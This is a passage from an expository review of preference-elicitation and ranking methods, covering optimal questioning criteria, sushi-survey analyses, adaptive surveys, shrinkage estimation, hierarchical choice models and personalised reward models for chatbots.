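The sign of the covariance term can change which pair appears least certain. Suppose the estimates are 0.3 for tuna, 0 for shrimp and 0.6 for sea urchin, each with a variance of 0.04. Suppose also that the errors for tuna and shrimp have a covariance of 0.03 and the other covariances are zero.

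| Pair | Correct ratio | Ratio from the printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| Tuna and shrimp | 2.12 | 0.80 |
| Tuna and sea urchin | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Shrimp and sea urchin | 2.12 | 2.12 |

The least certain pair is tuna and sea urchin, but the printed formula selects tuna and shrimp. Positive covariances are common, for example when the analyst fixes one alternative's δ at zero and measures the others against it. The paper doesn't show what the researchers' program calculated, and the plus sign may be only a misprint.

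Choosing people by their attributes also makes the results depend more on the model. In the example, D-optimality favours people of extreme ages, who are the most informative if preferences change linearly with age. Suppose the preference for tuna over shrimp is actually 1 − 0.5x², so that people of average age prefer tuna and the young and the old prefer shrimp. On average, the population prefers tuna by 0.5. But if the survey asks only people two standard deviations from the average age, they all prefer shrimp by 1, and a straight line fitted to their answers puts shrimp first for the whole population. Including some people chosen at random would help reveal the mistake.

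*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) found another limit to D-optimality. It compared ways of choosing, in batches of 50, which pairs of chatbot responses people should judge to train a reward model. D-optimality did well at first but then had difficulty improving further. The version tested did not use the answers people had already given, whereas the 2013 algorithm refits its model after each answer. The best method in the comparison combined D-optimality with a rule favouring pairs whose outcome was uncertain.

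### Adding question types and costs

Full rankings take time, and the decision-maker is not always available to answer questions. *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) extends the 2013 approach to address both problems. In its main example, a small group of people must choose among many job candidates. A computer system questions other employees and uses their answers to predict what the group would want.

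This can work because the model uses the same table of weights for everyone. If employees with a technical background put more weight on programming skill, the model predicts that decision-makers with that background will too. It has no separate δ_j for each candidate, so its predictions depend only on recorded attributes.

Each question asks a person to rank their top k of any l alternatives. A pairwise comparison is the top 1 of 2, and a full ranking of ten is the top 9 of 10, since the first nine places determine the last. At each step, the algorithm compares every combination of person and question and picks the one with the highest expected information gain per dollar. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that looking only one step ahead can give much worse results than planning several questions together, but planning is hard to compute.

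Their version of the 2013 criterion checks every pair of alternatives for every member of the deciding group and uses the lowest ratio. When the aim is to predict one person's top few choices, it skips pairs that don't affect the result. For example, to find someone's three favourites in any order, it compares only the predicted top three with the rest. This avoids spending money on ordering the alternatives near the bottom.

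To find out what questions cost, the researchers paid 408 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to rank hotels in New York. Each hotel came with a guest rating, a price, and travel times to Times Square and the nearest airport. The time to rank a full set rose by about 5.3 seconds per hotel. When there were always ten hotels, asking for one more place in the ranking added only 1.4 seconds to a basic 32, probably because people spent most of the time reading. The workers' average pay came to $3.16 an hour, which gives these costs:

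| Question | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between 2 hotels | 11 seconds | $0.009 |
| Pick a favourite from 10 | 34 seconds | $0.029 |
| Rank all 10 | 53 seconds | $0.047 |

A full ranking of ten therefore takes as long as five pairwise comparisons. In the Plackett-Luce model it is equivalent to nine choices in a row, most of them from more than two options, so it seems an efficient use of people's time. Picking one favourite from ten seems inefficient, because people have to read about all the hotels but make only one choice. But the experiment measured only speed, not accuracy. If people are careless about the lower places, a full ranking will be less informative than the model assumes. The times may also be quite different for familiar foods, which need no reading.

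Zhao and colleagues then simulated a group of five decision-makers and 20 other people, with ten alternatives. Each simulation began with 50 random pairwise comparisons and a budget of $0.90, enough for 19 full rankings or about 95 more pairwise comparisons. The goal was to estimate each alternative's probability of winning under two voting rules that involve chance. In one, the group picks a member at random and adopts her favourite.

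Over 400 simulations, D-optimality, E-optimality and the new criterion performed about equally well, and all three beat random questions. Reaching the same accuracy took 20% less money with the new criterion than with random questions under one voting rule, and 23.5% less under the other. D-optimality almost always selected full rankings, while the other two also selected some pairwise comparisons. All three rarely used questions asking for a favourite from ten, which the random method used more often. Some of the savings may therefore come from avoiding a poor type of question, and always asking for full rankings might achieve much of the benefit. The simulated people answered exactly as the model assumes, so the simulations do not test how well the method would predict real decision-makers.

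### Choosing annotators for reward models

Language model developers face a similar choice when they pay annotators to compare responses. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses D-optimality to choose a conversation and an annotator together. According to a review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), work of this kind usually gives each annotator a reliability β, which multiplies the difference between the scores of two responses. An annotator with a high β therefore nearly always picks the response with the higher score.

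The most reliable annotator is not always the best one to ask. The information in an answer is proportional to β² × P(1 − P), where β is the annotator's reliability and P is the probability that they pick the higher-scored response. If the two responses have equal scores, an annotator with a β of 2 gives four times as much information as one with a β of 1. But if the scores differ by 2, the more reliable annotator's answer is almost certain in advance, so the less reliable one gives about 1.5 times as much information.

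These methods estimate one shared ranking and assume that annotators differ only in how closely they follow it. This works for questions with a right answer. But on matters of taste, someone who consistently prefers short responses when most people like long ones would look unreliable, and the method might stop asking her. The review also notes that many of these models assume an annotator is equally reliable on every subject.

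### Adaptive surveys of groups

Two methods published in 2026 address surveys of whole groups. Their aims are similar, but one is for population rankings and the other mainly makes predictions about individuals.

*Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) presents a method for estimating what proportion of people would choose each product from a full range. Asking people to choose from the whole range is most direct, but a long list may put them off answering. The method therefore selects which products to include in each question. It estimates how much an answer would reduce uncertainty about the proportions, then multiplies this by the chance of getting an answer, estimated from the response rates for earlier questions of the same length. Suppose a question with seven options would provide 1 unit of information but only 40%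 of people would answer it, while one with three options would provide 0.6 units and 90% would answer. The expected gains are 0.40 and 0.54, so the shorter question is better.

They tested this in a simulation with seven products and 100 questions:

| How the next question was chosen | Squared error at the end |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.0130 |
| Most information, ignoring response rates | 0.0152 |
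| Most information, allowing for response rates | 0.0119 |
| The same, with a faster search | 0.0117 |

Ignoring response rates was worse than choosing at random, and allowing for them reduced the error by about 10%, a modest improvement. The paper gives no margins of error. The faster search checked 80 of the 120 possible questions each time and took 2.3 seconds in total instead of 2.8, so the time saved would matter only for a much larger range of products.

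This method serves only the population ranking, because it estimates a single set of proportions and has no personal component. It also assumes that the same proportions explain the answers however many options a question offers, as in the Plackett-Luce model. This assumption fails for the divided group described earlier, where pairwise votes and choices among three imply different shares for option a. The estimate would then depend on which questions the algorithm asked.

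Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Whom to Query for What*, choose both the questions and the people. Their system has two parts. A language model, trained on other people's survey answers, predicts how each person will answer from what she has said so far. A second, much smaller model places people on a network that links them to their demographic groups and to the answers they have given. Each round of the survey has four steps:

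1. The language model estimates how much each possible question would reduce its uncertainty about everyone's answers to a set of target questions, and the system picks the best one.
2. The network model groups similar people into clusters, and the system puts the question to the person at the centre of each cluster.
3. The network model uses their answers to fill in the likely answers of everyone else.
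4. Both models update their predictions for the next round.

The researchers tested the system on existing data from three surveys, covering American politics, social issues and economic behaviour. They trained it on people from the South of the United States and tested it on people from the West. In each test it could choose from 20 questions to ask, and it had to predict answers to five others. On the political survey, when it could ask only 10% of people in each round, its predictions after four rounds were 12.6% more accurate than those of the best rival method.

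Most of this advantage seems to come from filling in missing answers. The rival methods either left them blank or guessed each person's answers without using other people's. A separate test compared the system's choice of people with a random choice, using the political survey and asking half the people in each round:

| Who answered | Accuracy for everyone | Accuracy for the 10% who were hardest to predict |
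|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 76.0% | 47.7% |
| A random half | 79.3% | 71.4% |
| The half chosen by the system | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| Everybody | 80.6% | 86.1% |

Even with no answers, the system was right 76% of the time because it already knew people's party, ideology and other characteristics. Choosing respondents carefully added less than one percentage point overall, but 6.6 points for the people who were hardest to predict, defined as those for whom seeing their own answers improved predictions most. Recorded attributes explain these people's tastes poorly, as with Ben and his dislike of shrimp, so the best way to learn what they want is to ask them.

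Ding and colleagues also tried planning several questions ahead, which Zhao and colleagues had considered too hard to compute. With 10% of people answering in each round, planning ahead gave an overall accuracy of 48.5%, compared with 48.8% for choosing one question at a time. Planning ahead helped slightly with some people who were hard to predict, but not consistently, so choosing one question at a time seems good enough for surveys like these.

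The paper calls its method "group elicitation", but it calculates the group's uncertainty by summing the uncertainty about each individual, and it measures success by how many individual answers it predicts correctly. This is the right test for personalised choice but a poor one for a joint decision. If 60% of people support a policy, a system that predicts "support" for everyone is right about 60% of them but estimates support at 100%.

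Asking the person at the centre of each cluster does not give a representative sample. If one cluster contains 90 people who support a policy and another contains 10 who oppose it, asking one person from each gives a vote of one to one. A survey for a joint decision would need answers weighted by cluster size or respondents chosen at random.

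## How questioning strategies performed when shared taste was weak or strong

Azari Soufiani and colleagues tested their questioning strategies on two simulated populations of 100 people, one with weak shared taste and one with strong. In both, they drew the attributes and the weights in the table B from normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. The populations differed in two ways:

| | Weak shared taste | Strong shared taste |
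|---|---|---|
| Variance of the intrinsic utilities δ | 0.01 | 1 |
| Variance of the noise | 1 | 0.25 |

The researchers compared four strategies for choosing whom to question next: random choice, D-optimality, E-optimality and their proposed criterion for social choice.

They refitted the model after every answer, from the first to the 100th. For the population ranking, they calculated the Kendall correlation between the estimated and true orders of the δ values. For individual rankings, they compared the predicted order for each of the 100 people with that person's true, noise-free order. Every strategy questioned the same 100 people, so the scores could differ only before all 100 had been questioned.

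| Ranking | Shared taste | Strategies, best first | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Weak | No clear order | None |
| Population | Strong | E-optimality, proposed, random, D-optimality | With 34 to 44 people, E-optimality and proposed beat random (90% confidence) |
| Individual | Weak, under 50 people asked | Proposed, then E-optimality and random about equal, then D-optimality | With 24 or 25 people, E-optimality beat D-optimality (90%); E-optimality beat random, and proposed beat both E-optimality and D-optimality (75%) |
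| Individual | Strong | E-optimality, proposed, random, D-optimality | With 29 to 42 people, E-optimality beat D-optimality (90%) |

For strong shared taste, the paper gives these intervals as examples and reports that only a few differences reached 90% confidence. Azari Soufiani's doctoral thesis, *Revisiting Random Utility Models* (2014), includes the same experiments and graphs the correlations. For the population ranking, they were between 0 and 0.1 when shared taste was weak and between 0.3 and 0.45 when it was strong. For individual rankings, they were between about 0.55 and 0.8.

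This is weak evidence for ranking the strategies. Four strategies make six pairs, so comparing them across two populations and two goals gives 24 comparisons at each sample size. If all the strategies were equally good, two or three of the 24 would still reach 90% confidence by chance, and six would reach 75%. A result that holds at every sample size from 34 to 44 people also doesn't count as eleven separate confirmations, because each sample contains nearly all the answers in the one before.

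The paper concludes that the proposed criterion can significantly improve precision compared with random questioning and some standard criteria. When shared taste is strong, the results support this for the population ranking, but only against random questioning and only for part of the range. E-optimality generally did slightly better there, although the new criterion was designed for that purpose.

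D-optimality selects some questions to estimate B, which the population ranking doesn't depend on. This readily explains its poor results for that ranking, but its poor results for individual rankings are harder to explain because those rankings do depend on B.

The experiments also can't show whether the two goals call for different questions, because they never tested a strategy designed for individual rankings. The researchers used the social-choice criterion for both goals, and the other strategies did not depend on the goal. The tests therefore compared two ways of scoring the same strategies.

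### Two changes at once

Moving from weak to strong shared taste also cut the noise to a quarter. Rankings depend only on how large utilities are relative to the noise, so this has the same effect as making everyone's personal tastes stronger.

To see how much changed, suppose people have two attributes and alternatives have three, as in the paper's illustration of the model. (It does not give the numbers for the simulations.) Each of the six pairings of attributes adds 1 to the personal variance, so p² is 6:

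| | Weak shared taste | Strong shared taste |
|---|---|---|
| Shared share | 0.2% | 14% |
| Shared variance relative to noise | 0.01 | 4 |
| Personal variance relative to noise | 6 | 24 |

With these numbers, taste would have been mostly personal even in the "strong" population. If a strategy did better in one population than in the other, the cause could be the difference in how much taste was shared, the clearer answers, or both. For example, the proposed criterion came first for individual rankings in the weak population and second in the strong one, but noise could explain that difference.

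The strategies also had little shared taste to detect in the weak population. Suppose 50 people reported their exact utilities and an analyst averaged them. The error variance of each average would be (6 + 1)/50, or 0.14, which is 14 times the variance of the δ values. By the agreement formula given earlier, the expected correlation with the true order would be only 0.17. Raising it to 0.5 would take 700 people. With so little information in the answers, it is unsurprising that the strategies did not clearly differ.

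In the strong population, the same simple average would have a correlation of 0.78, far above the 0.3 to 0.45 in the thesis. Rankings contain less information than exact utilities, but probably not enough less to explain the gap. The simulations may have used many more attributes, since about eight of each kind would lower the simple average's correlation to 0.46. Otherwise, fitting the model must have added a lot of error, and some of the differences between strategies could reflect how well the fitting worked rather than the choice of whom to question.

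The 2018 follow-up by Zhao and colleagues did not vary the strength of shared taste. Its model had no δ and its simulated attributes had a mean of zero, so no alternative was better than another for the population at large, and the shared share was zero. Even so, when $0.85 had been spent, carefully chosen questions predicted the choices of a particular group of five people with about 15% less error than random questions. Careful questioning can therefore reduce error without strong shared taste, at least when the decision is for a small group.

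### The sushi test

Nobody knows the true δ values for real people, so to test the strategies on the sushi survey, Azari Soufiani and colleagues fitted their model to 1,000 of the 5,000 respondents, leaving out categorical attributes, and treated the fitted values as the truth. They then checked how well each strategy recovered those values from far fewer people.

No strategy in the thesis recovered the population ranking well, with correlations between about −0.1 and 0.1 even with as many as 90 people. Correlations for individual rankings were between 0.25 and 0.75. The proposed criterion generally did best for individuals, and D-optimality and E-optimality were close to random. However, none of the differences reached 90% confidence.

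The individual correlations measure agreement with the order the 1,000-person model assigned to each person, not the order they gave in the survey. A high correlation therefore shows that a small sample can reproduce the larger model, but not that either model predicts what people like.

The researchers interpret the low correlations as suggesting that sushi preferences are probably highly personal, with a small shared component, but they did not test this. Other analyses of the survey suggest that some preferences are widely shared. *A novel sandwich algorithm for empirical Bayes analysis of rank data* (2017) divides the respondents into 24 categories by gender, age and region, and compares four kinds of fish sushi. Fatty tuna was the most popular in every category, though the order of the other three varied a good deal. In a sample of the rankings analysed in *Clustered Mallows Model* (2024),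 fatty tuna was clearly the most preferred of the ten kinds and cucumber roll the least. Several pairs were nearly tied, such as tuna and shrimp at 54% to 46%.

*Modeling Preferences* (2023) sorts the respondents into eight classes with different tastes. The largest, with only 20% of respondents, ranks sea urchin first, while the smallest, with 5%, ranks egg first. But five of the classes, which together make up 75% of respondents, rank fatty tuna in their top three.

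Knowing only the most and least popular kinds of sushi is enough to do better than any strategy in the 2013 test. Ten kinds make 45 pairs, and 17 of them include fatty tuna or cucumber roll. Putting fatty tuna first, cucumber roll last and the other eight in random order would give an expected correlation of 17/45, or 0.38, with the order of popularity. Full rankings from 90 people would presumably contain at least that much information. Weak shared taste is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the δ values may not have measured popularity at all.

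### Why attributes need to be centred

The δ values give the order of average utility only if people's attributes are centred so that their mean, x̄, is zero.

Suppose a survey codes age groups from 0, the youngest, to 5, the oldest, and that all the respondents are in groups 2, 3 and 4, in equal numbers. Their preference for tuna over shrimp is −0.5 + 0.4 × age group. An analyst who has only a small sample might estimate the average preference correctly but get the slope wrong, at 0.2 instead of 0.4:

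| Age group | True preference for tuna | Estimate from a small sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody in the survey) | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Everyone in the survey prefers tuna, but the true difference between the δ values, shown in the first row, puts shrimp first. The δ ranking is therefore wrong for the whole population, even though everyone agrees.

The small sample also reverses the order of the δ values, so the two columns have no agreement on the population ranking, even though the small sample predicts every respondent's preference correctly. The sushi test produced a milder version of this pattern, which could come from uncentred attributes as easily as from weak shared taste.

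The reversal happens because the δ values describe people far from anyone in the survey, so a small error in the slope has a large effect on them. With one attribute, leaving it uncentred multiplies the variance of the estimated difference by 1 + x̄²/v, where v is the variance of the attribute. Here the factor is 1 + 9/0.67, or 14.5.

Neither the paper nor the thesis mentions centring the attributes for the sushi test. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (Zhao, Liu and Xia, 2020) later used the same survey and coded age from 0 to 5. If the 2013 test used the same coding, its δ values described the youngest age group, not the average respondent.

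The 2020 paper also gives an example of a model that can predict well and still be misleading. Two sets of weights predict exactly the same choices between two cars, but one implies that richer people are more put off by a high price and the other implies that they are attracted by it. Similarly, accurate individual rankings don't show that a model has correctly separated shared taste from personal taste.

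The analyst can correct the population ranking without refitting the model by ordering the alternatives by δ_j + x̄ B z_j. Only people's attributes matter here, because adding a constant to the price of every kind of sushi would change all of one person's utilities by the same amount, without changing her ranking.

Centring can matter in simulations too, because attributes drawn from a distribution with mean zero rarely average exactly zero among 100 people. With two attributes for people and three for alternatives, the term x̄ B z_j would typically have a variance of about 0.06 across alternatives. This is negligible compared with the variance of the δ values in the strong population, but six times their variance in the weak one. A joint decision for those particular 100 people should therefore use their average utilities, which could put the alternatives in quite a different order from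 the δ values.

Repeating the test with centred attributes would be a simple check on the sushi result. If the correlations for the population ranking were still close to zero, the case for weak shared taste would be stronger. It would also help to compare the average positions of the ten kinds among 90 random respondents with those among all 5,000, which requires no model.

### Choosing books and films from their reviews

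The 2013 model personalises only through recorded attributes. In *Ranking with Social Cues*, Analytis, Delfino and colleagues (2017) instead learned each person's preferences from her own choices and tested the results on real people. They ran one experiment on books and another on films, each with 60 participants, mostly German students. Every participant made 200 choices between two items, drawn from 83 novels on Amazon or 98 films on IMDb, and saw only each item's average review score and number of reviews. At the end, participants received one of the items they had chosen, picked at random, so they had a reason to choose carefully.

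The researchers first pooled everyone's choices. They fitted each model to 10,000 of the 12,000 choices, used it to predict the other 2,000, and averaged the results over 100 random splits:

| Pooled model | Books | Films |
|---|---|---|
| More reviews wins | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Higher average score wins | 65.5% | 71.7% |
| Logistic regression on scores and numbers of reviews | 69.3% | 74.5% |
| Logistic regression on score difference and log ratio of reviews | 73.6% | 79.2% |
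| Neural network | 74.2% | 79.1% |

The logarithm helped because each extra review mattered less as the total grew. In the pooled regression, doubling the number of reviews offset a score about 0.37 points lower for books (on a five-point scale) and 0.1 points lower for films (on a ten-point scale). The neural network was hardly more accurate than the best regression, so a more complicated model of the average person's preferences would probably not have helped much.

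When the researchers trained a separate model for each participant on 180 of that person's choices and tested it on the rest, accuracy was more than 10% higher than with the best pooled model for books, and 5% higher for films. They also trained models on 20 and 100 choices, and report that the individual models were clearly better once they had enough data.

The pooled models were less accurate for books than for films, while the individual models were more accurate for books. Analytis and colleagues conclude that people differed more in how they chose books, and that each person followed their own rule consistently. This is reasonable, because inconsistent answers would have made the individual models less accurate too. Most participants still considered both popularity and the score but gave more weight to the score, including 47 of the 60 in the book experiment and 50 in the film experiment.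 A few relied on just one, including five in the book experiment who used only popularity and four who used only the score.

The study shows that a person's own answers can reveal stable preferences that a pooled model misses, but the size of the gain depends partly on the pairs the researchers chose. In 90% of the pairs, one item had the higher score and the other had more reviews, which is where people with different priorities disagree. On a real website, one item will often be better on both measures, and a personal model adds little in those cases because nearly everyone would choose that item. Participants also knew nothing about the plot, author or genre, so the experiments measured how people use reviews rather than their taste in books and films.

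The two experiments also do not isolate the effect of shared taste, because they used different participants, items and rating scales. They did not compare questioning strategies either, since everyone answered randomly generated questions.

### An experiment that varies only shared taste

A new simulation could change the shared share while keeping everything else the same. Let h be the shared share, and give person i this utility for alternative j:

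u_ij = √h × a_j + √(1 − h) × b_ij + ε_ij

The shared values a_j and the personal values b_ij each have a variance of 1, and the noise ε_ij has a variance of 0.5. The total variance of stable taste is then 1 for every h. Increasing the shared part without reducing the personal part would also make answers clearer relative to the noise.

The simulation could use 500 people, ten alternatives and a budget of 50 full rankings, with h set to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Each simulated population should keep the same a_j, b_ij and ε_ij at all five levels, so that only their proportions change. Recorded attributes, centred on zero, could account for half of the variance of b_ij, and unrecorded tastes for the rest.

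The strategies should include random questioning, D-optimality, E-optimality and the social-choice criterion, as in 2013, along with a criterion designed for individuals. Researchers could approximate this personalised criterion by averaging its score over a random sample of 50 people. With ten alternatives, this takes 45 × 50 = 2,250 ratios for each candidate, which is easy for a modern computer.

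The correct population ranking would be the order of average utility among the 500 people. For individual rankings, the test should use only people whom none of the strategies has questioned. Even a perfect model based on recorded attributes would have an expected correlation with their true rankings of only 0.53 when h is 10%, compared with 0.86 when it is 90%. The test should therefore compare strategies at the same level of h. If their order changes as h rises, the strength of shared taste affects which strategy is best. To find out whether noise also matters, the researchers could then hold h at 50% and vary only the noise.

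Researchers should decide in advance to compare the strategies after 25 and 50 answers, instead of looking for significant differences at every sample size. The number of simulations needed depends on how much the results vary. If the difference between two strategies has a standard deviation of 0.15 across populations, about 600 populations at each level of shared taste would give a 90% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.02 at the 5% significance level.

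Researchers studying real people can vary how much taste a group shares by choosing who is in it. They could use a large survey in which everyone ranked the same items twice to form some groups with similar tastes and others with more varied tastes. They should form the groups from the first round of rankings and test the strategies on the second, because people can look similar in one round by chance. They should also match the groups on how consistently people answered, so that the answers are equally noisy in each group.

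## Combining the population's answers with one person's

If people mostly share the same tastes and their answers are noisy, the average of everyone else's answers can predict what Aiko likes better than five of her own. An analyst who has both can combine them using shrinkage, the weighted average mentioned earlier, which pulls Aiko's figures towards the population's.

Suppose a survey has measured an alternative's shared value precisely, and one person has rated the alternative n times. As before, the shared value misses her true liking by an error with variance p², and her own average misses it by an error with variance σ²/n. If her average gets a weight of w and the shared value gets 1 − w, the combined error has variance

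w² × σ²/n + (1 − w)² × p²

This is smallest when w × σ²/n = (1 − w) × p², so the best weight on her own answers is

w = np² / (np² + σ²)

With that weight, the error variance is p²σ²/(np² + σ²).

| | p² = 0.05, σ² = 1, five answers | p² = 1, σ² = 1, one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the population average | 0.05 | 1 |
| Error of her own average | 0.20 | 1 |
| Best weight on her own average | 0.2 | 0.5 |
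| Error of the shrinkage estimate | 0.04 | 0.5 |

Her own average is as accurate as the population's when she has given n = σ²/p² answers, since σ²/n then equals p². The population average is therefore as informative as σ²/p² of her own answers. In the first column this number is 20, so with her five answers the analyst has the equivalent of 25, and the error variance is 1/25.

In the two-round sushi survey, the averages predicted that Aiko would give tuna 5.5, but her two ratings averaged 6.5. With p² at 0.3 and σ² at 0.2, the weight on her own ratings is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If we treat the averages as exact, the best estimate of her liking for tuna is therefore 6.25.

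Shrinkage improves a person's ranking less than it reduces the error in her ratings. If each person in that survey had rated every item once, shrinkage would reduce the error variance of her ratings from 0.20 to 0.12. By the same geometry as the agreement formula, her own ratings would match her true order on 82% of pairs and the shrinkage estimates on 84%, compared with 72% for the population ranking.

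An analyst who knows people's attributes can shrink a person's answer towards the prediction for similar people instead of the overall average. In the earlier example, p² is 1.0, attributes account for 0.3 of it, and σ² is 0.5. Predicting Ben's taste from his age and income leaves an error variance of 0.7, because the prediction leaves out his dislike of shrimp. One answer from Ben has an error variance of 0.5. Combining the two reduces the error variance to 0.7 × 0.5/(0.7 + 0.5), or about 0.29.

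### Estimating the weight

The weight depends on p² and σ², which the analyst usually has to estimate from the same data. *The Future of Indirect Evidence* (Efron, 2010) illustrates this with 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. Their batting averages, the proportion of attempts that were hits, had a mean of 0.265. The averages were spread only a little more widely than chance would produce, so the method gave each player's own record a weight of about 0.21. When the season ended, the resulting predictions had less than a third of the total squared error of the players' own early averages.

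The statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein had proved a surprising result about this method. For four or more players, it has a lower expected total squared error than their own averages whatever their true abilities are, provided that the errors are independent and normal with the same known variance. But a lower total doesn't mean that everybody gets a better estimate:

| Player | Early average | Shrinkage estimate | Rest of the season |
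|---|---|---|---|
| Roberto Clemente | 0.400 | 0.294 | 0.346 |
| Thurman Munson | 0.178 | 0.247 | 0.316 |

Shrinkage halved the error for Munson. For Clemente, a star hitter, it replaced an estimate that was 0.054 too high with one that was 0.052 too low. Efron calls this the "Clemente problem". The method treats a truly exceptional person as someone who has probably been lucky.

The same problem affects people with unusual tastes, whom the population ranking also fits worst. Shrinkage is expected to do worse than a person's own average when d² is greater than 2p² + σ²/n, where d is the difference between that person's true liking and the population's. With p² and σ² both at 1 and one answer per person, this applies to about 8% of people if tastes are normally distributed.

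A slightly wrong weight adds little error. Using 0.6 instead of 0.5 in the second column of the first table would raise the error variance from 0.50 to 0.52. As a person gives more answers, the best weight on their own average approaches 1, although *Optimal Model Averaging* (2021) shows that the best amount of shrinkage is never zero.

### Hierarchical models of choice

Ratings can be averaged, but there is no number to average when someone takes the train instead of driving. Hierarchical models of choice apply shrinkage to the weights behind people's choices instead. Danaf, Becker and colleagues (2019), in *Online Discrete Choice Models*, developed one for apps that recommend ways to travel. It has three levels, shown here with invented figures:

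| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Average weights, and how much they vary between people | The average traveller would pay £12 to save an hour |
| Individual | One person's usual weights | Aiko would usually pay £20 |
| Menu | Her weights when she faces a particular set of options | Aiko is late today and would pay £30 |

If the app could record how much Aiko would pay on each of M occasions, the shrinkage formula would again apply, and the weight on her own average would be Mb/(Mb + v), where b is the variance between people and v is the variance between one person's occasions. But the app records only her choices, so the method simulates many sets of values, covering all three levels, that fit everyone's choices. Choices contain less information than exact amounts, so the method gives the population more weight than the formula would.

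Fitting all three levels took about 12 hours in one test, so Danaf and colleagues refit the whole model only occasionally, such as overnight. After each choice, they update only the weights of the person who made it and hold the population's values fixed. This update takes seconds or minutes.

The first test used 10,000 simulated shoppers, who each chose one of three bunches of grapes, or none, eight times. After seven choices, the model assigned an average probability of 0.458 to the option the shopper chose next, compared with 0.397 when it used the population's weights for everyone. Fitting the full model to the first three choices and using the quick update for the next four also gave 0.458.

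The second test used a 1998 survey of train passengers in Switzerland. Each made nine hypothetical choices between driving, an ordinary train and Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed line. The model used eight choices to predict the ninth:

| Basis for the prediction | Average probability given to the actual choice | Correct when recommending one option |
|---|---|---|
| The population's weights | 0.509 | 60.9% |
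| The option the person had chosen most often | | 76.3% |
| The person's own weights | 0.717 | 77.0% |

Personalising greatly improved recommendations, but repeating a person's favourite achieved nearly all of that improvement. The model's advantage over this rule was similar after only two choices, at 72.5% to 71.3%. The model might be more useful when prices and journey times change enough to alter what people want, or when a new option appears.

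The population level still mattered after eight choices. When the researchers replaced its averages and variances with arbitrary values, the average probability fell from 0.717 to 0.630. Shrinking estimates for a person towards the wrong values can therefore discard much of the information in that person's answers.

Each passenger's value of time also varied little between choices. On a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation was 0.91 between people but 0.02 between one person's choices. However, each person answered all nine questions in one survey, so their circumstances, such as whether they were running late, didn't change between questions. Danaf and colleagues expect more variation when people use a real app.

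### Correcting each rater's scale

Shrinkage can also correct for the way people use a rating scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies it to reward models, which score a chatbot's responses. The method assumes that

person's rating = slope × reward model's score + offset + noise

Someone with a high offset gives generous ratings, and someone with a high slope uses more of the scale. The method estimates both for each person, then shrinks the estimates towards the population's values, with more shrinkage for people who have few ratings.

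Raj tested it on PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and rated the responses from 0 to 100. The test covered 1,394 people who had each given at least six ratings. The error is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings:

| Correction to the reward model's scores | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The same slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 | |
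| Separate values for each person, without shrinkage | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate values for each person, with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the improvement came from giving each person separate values, and shrinkage added about 1.6 percentage points. Shrinkage mattered more when people had given few ratings. Separate corrections needed about 20 ratings per person to match the common correction without shrinkage, but with it they did better than the common correction from five ratings onwards.

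With about three ratings per person, though, even the shrinkage estimates were worse than the common correction. With the right weights, they shouldn't be worse on average, so the method probably relied too much on people's own ratings. Raj recommends using the common correction until someone has given five ratings.

These figures come from tests on randomly chosen ratings, so the method could learn from other ratings in the same conversation. When Raj held out entire conversations, the improvement fell to 5.88%. On another dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful chatbot exchanges were, the improvement was 9.66%.

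In the main test, the method correctly predicted which of two responses a person preferred 68.34% of the time, exactly as often as the common correction did. They matched because multiplying both responses' scores by the same positive number, or adding the same number to both, can't change which is higher. For example, if the reward model gives two responses scores of 2 and 1, and Aiko has a slope of 10 and an offset of 50, her predicted ratings are 70 and 60. If Ben has a slope of 5 and an offset of 30, his are 40 and 35, so both people are predicted to prefer the first response.

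The method therefore personalises the ratings but gives everyone the same ranking, except for one of the 1,394 people, whose slightly negative slope would reverse the order. This exception did not affect the overall accuracy. Correcting the offset alone reduced the error by 7.46%, so most of the benefit came from identifying generous and strict raters. Differences in how generous raters are make up the person variance, which is not part of p².

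Better ratings can still be useful, since some methods of training language models depend on the size of the difference between two scores. But a drop in rating error is not evidence that a model has learned what different people prefer. Predictions also became worse for 28.1% of people. Raj recommends checking the effect on raters with minority views if a decision depends on them.

### Personal weights on common features

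To give people different rankings, a reward model has to let them value different things. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, do this by describing each response with a list of features that are the same for everyone, and giving each person their own weights. Suppose there are two features, detail and formality. Aiko's weights are 1 and 0.5, and Ben's are 0.5 and −1:

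| | Detail | Formality | Aiko's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Response B | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Aiko prefers A and Ben prefers B. In the 2013 model, they would have the same weights because they have the same age and income. Here the weights come from their own answers, so they can differ between Aiko and Ben.

Nobody has to name the features in advance. Training has two stages:

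1. The model learns the features and the weights together, from comparisons by many people. It needs to know which answers came from the same person.
2. For a new person, it keeps the features fixed and estimates only the weights. This is an ordinary logistic regression, which needs far fewer answers than training a new reward model.

This approach uses the population's answers to determine which features matter and one person's answers to determine how much each feature matters to her, rather than taking a weighted average of the two.

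Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) independently proposed the same design in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They also choose each new question to reduce the largest remaining uncertainty about a person's weights, much as E-optimality does, and estimate the weights from 10 to 20 answers. Real users preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. But this comparison does not show how much of that preference was due to personalisation, because some of the changes might have pleased almost anyone.

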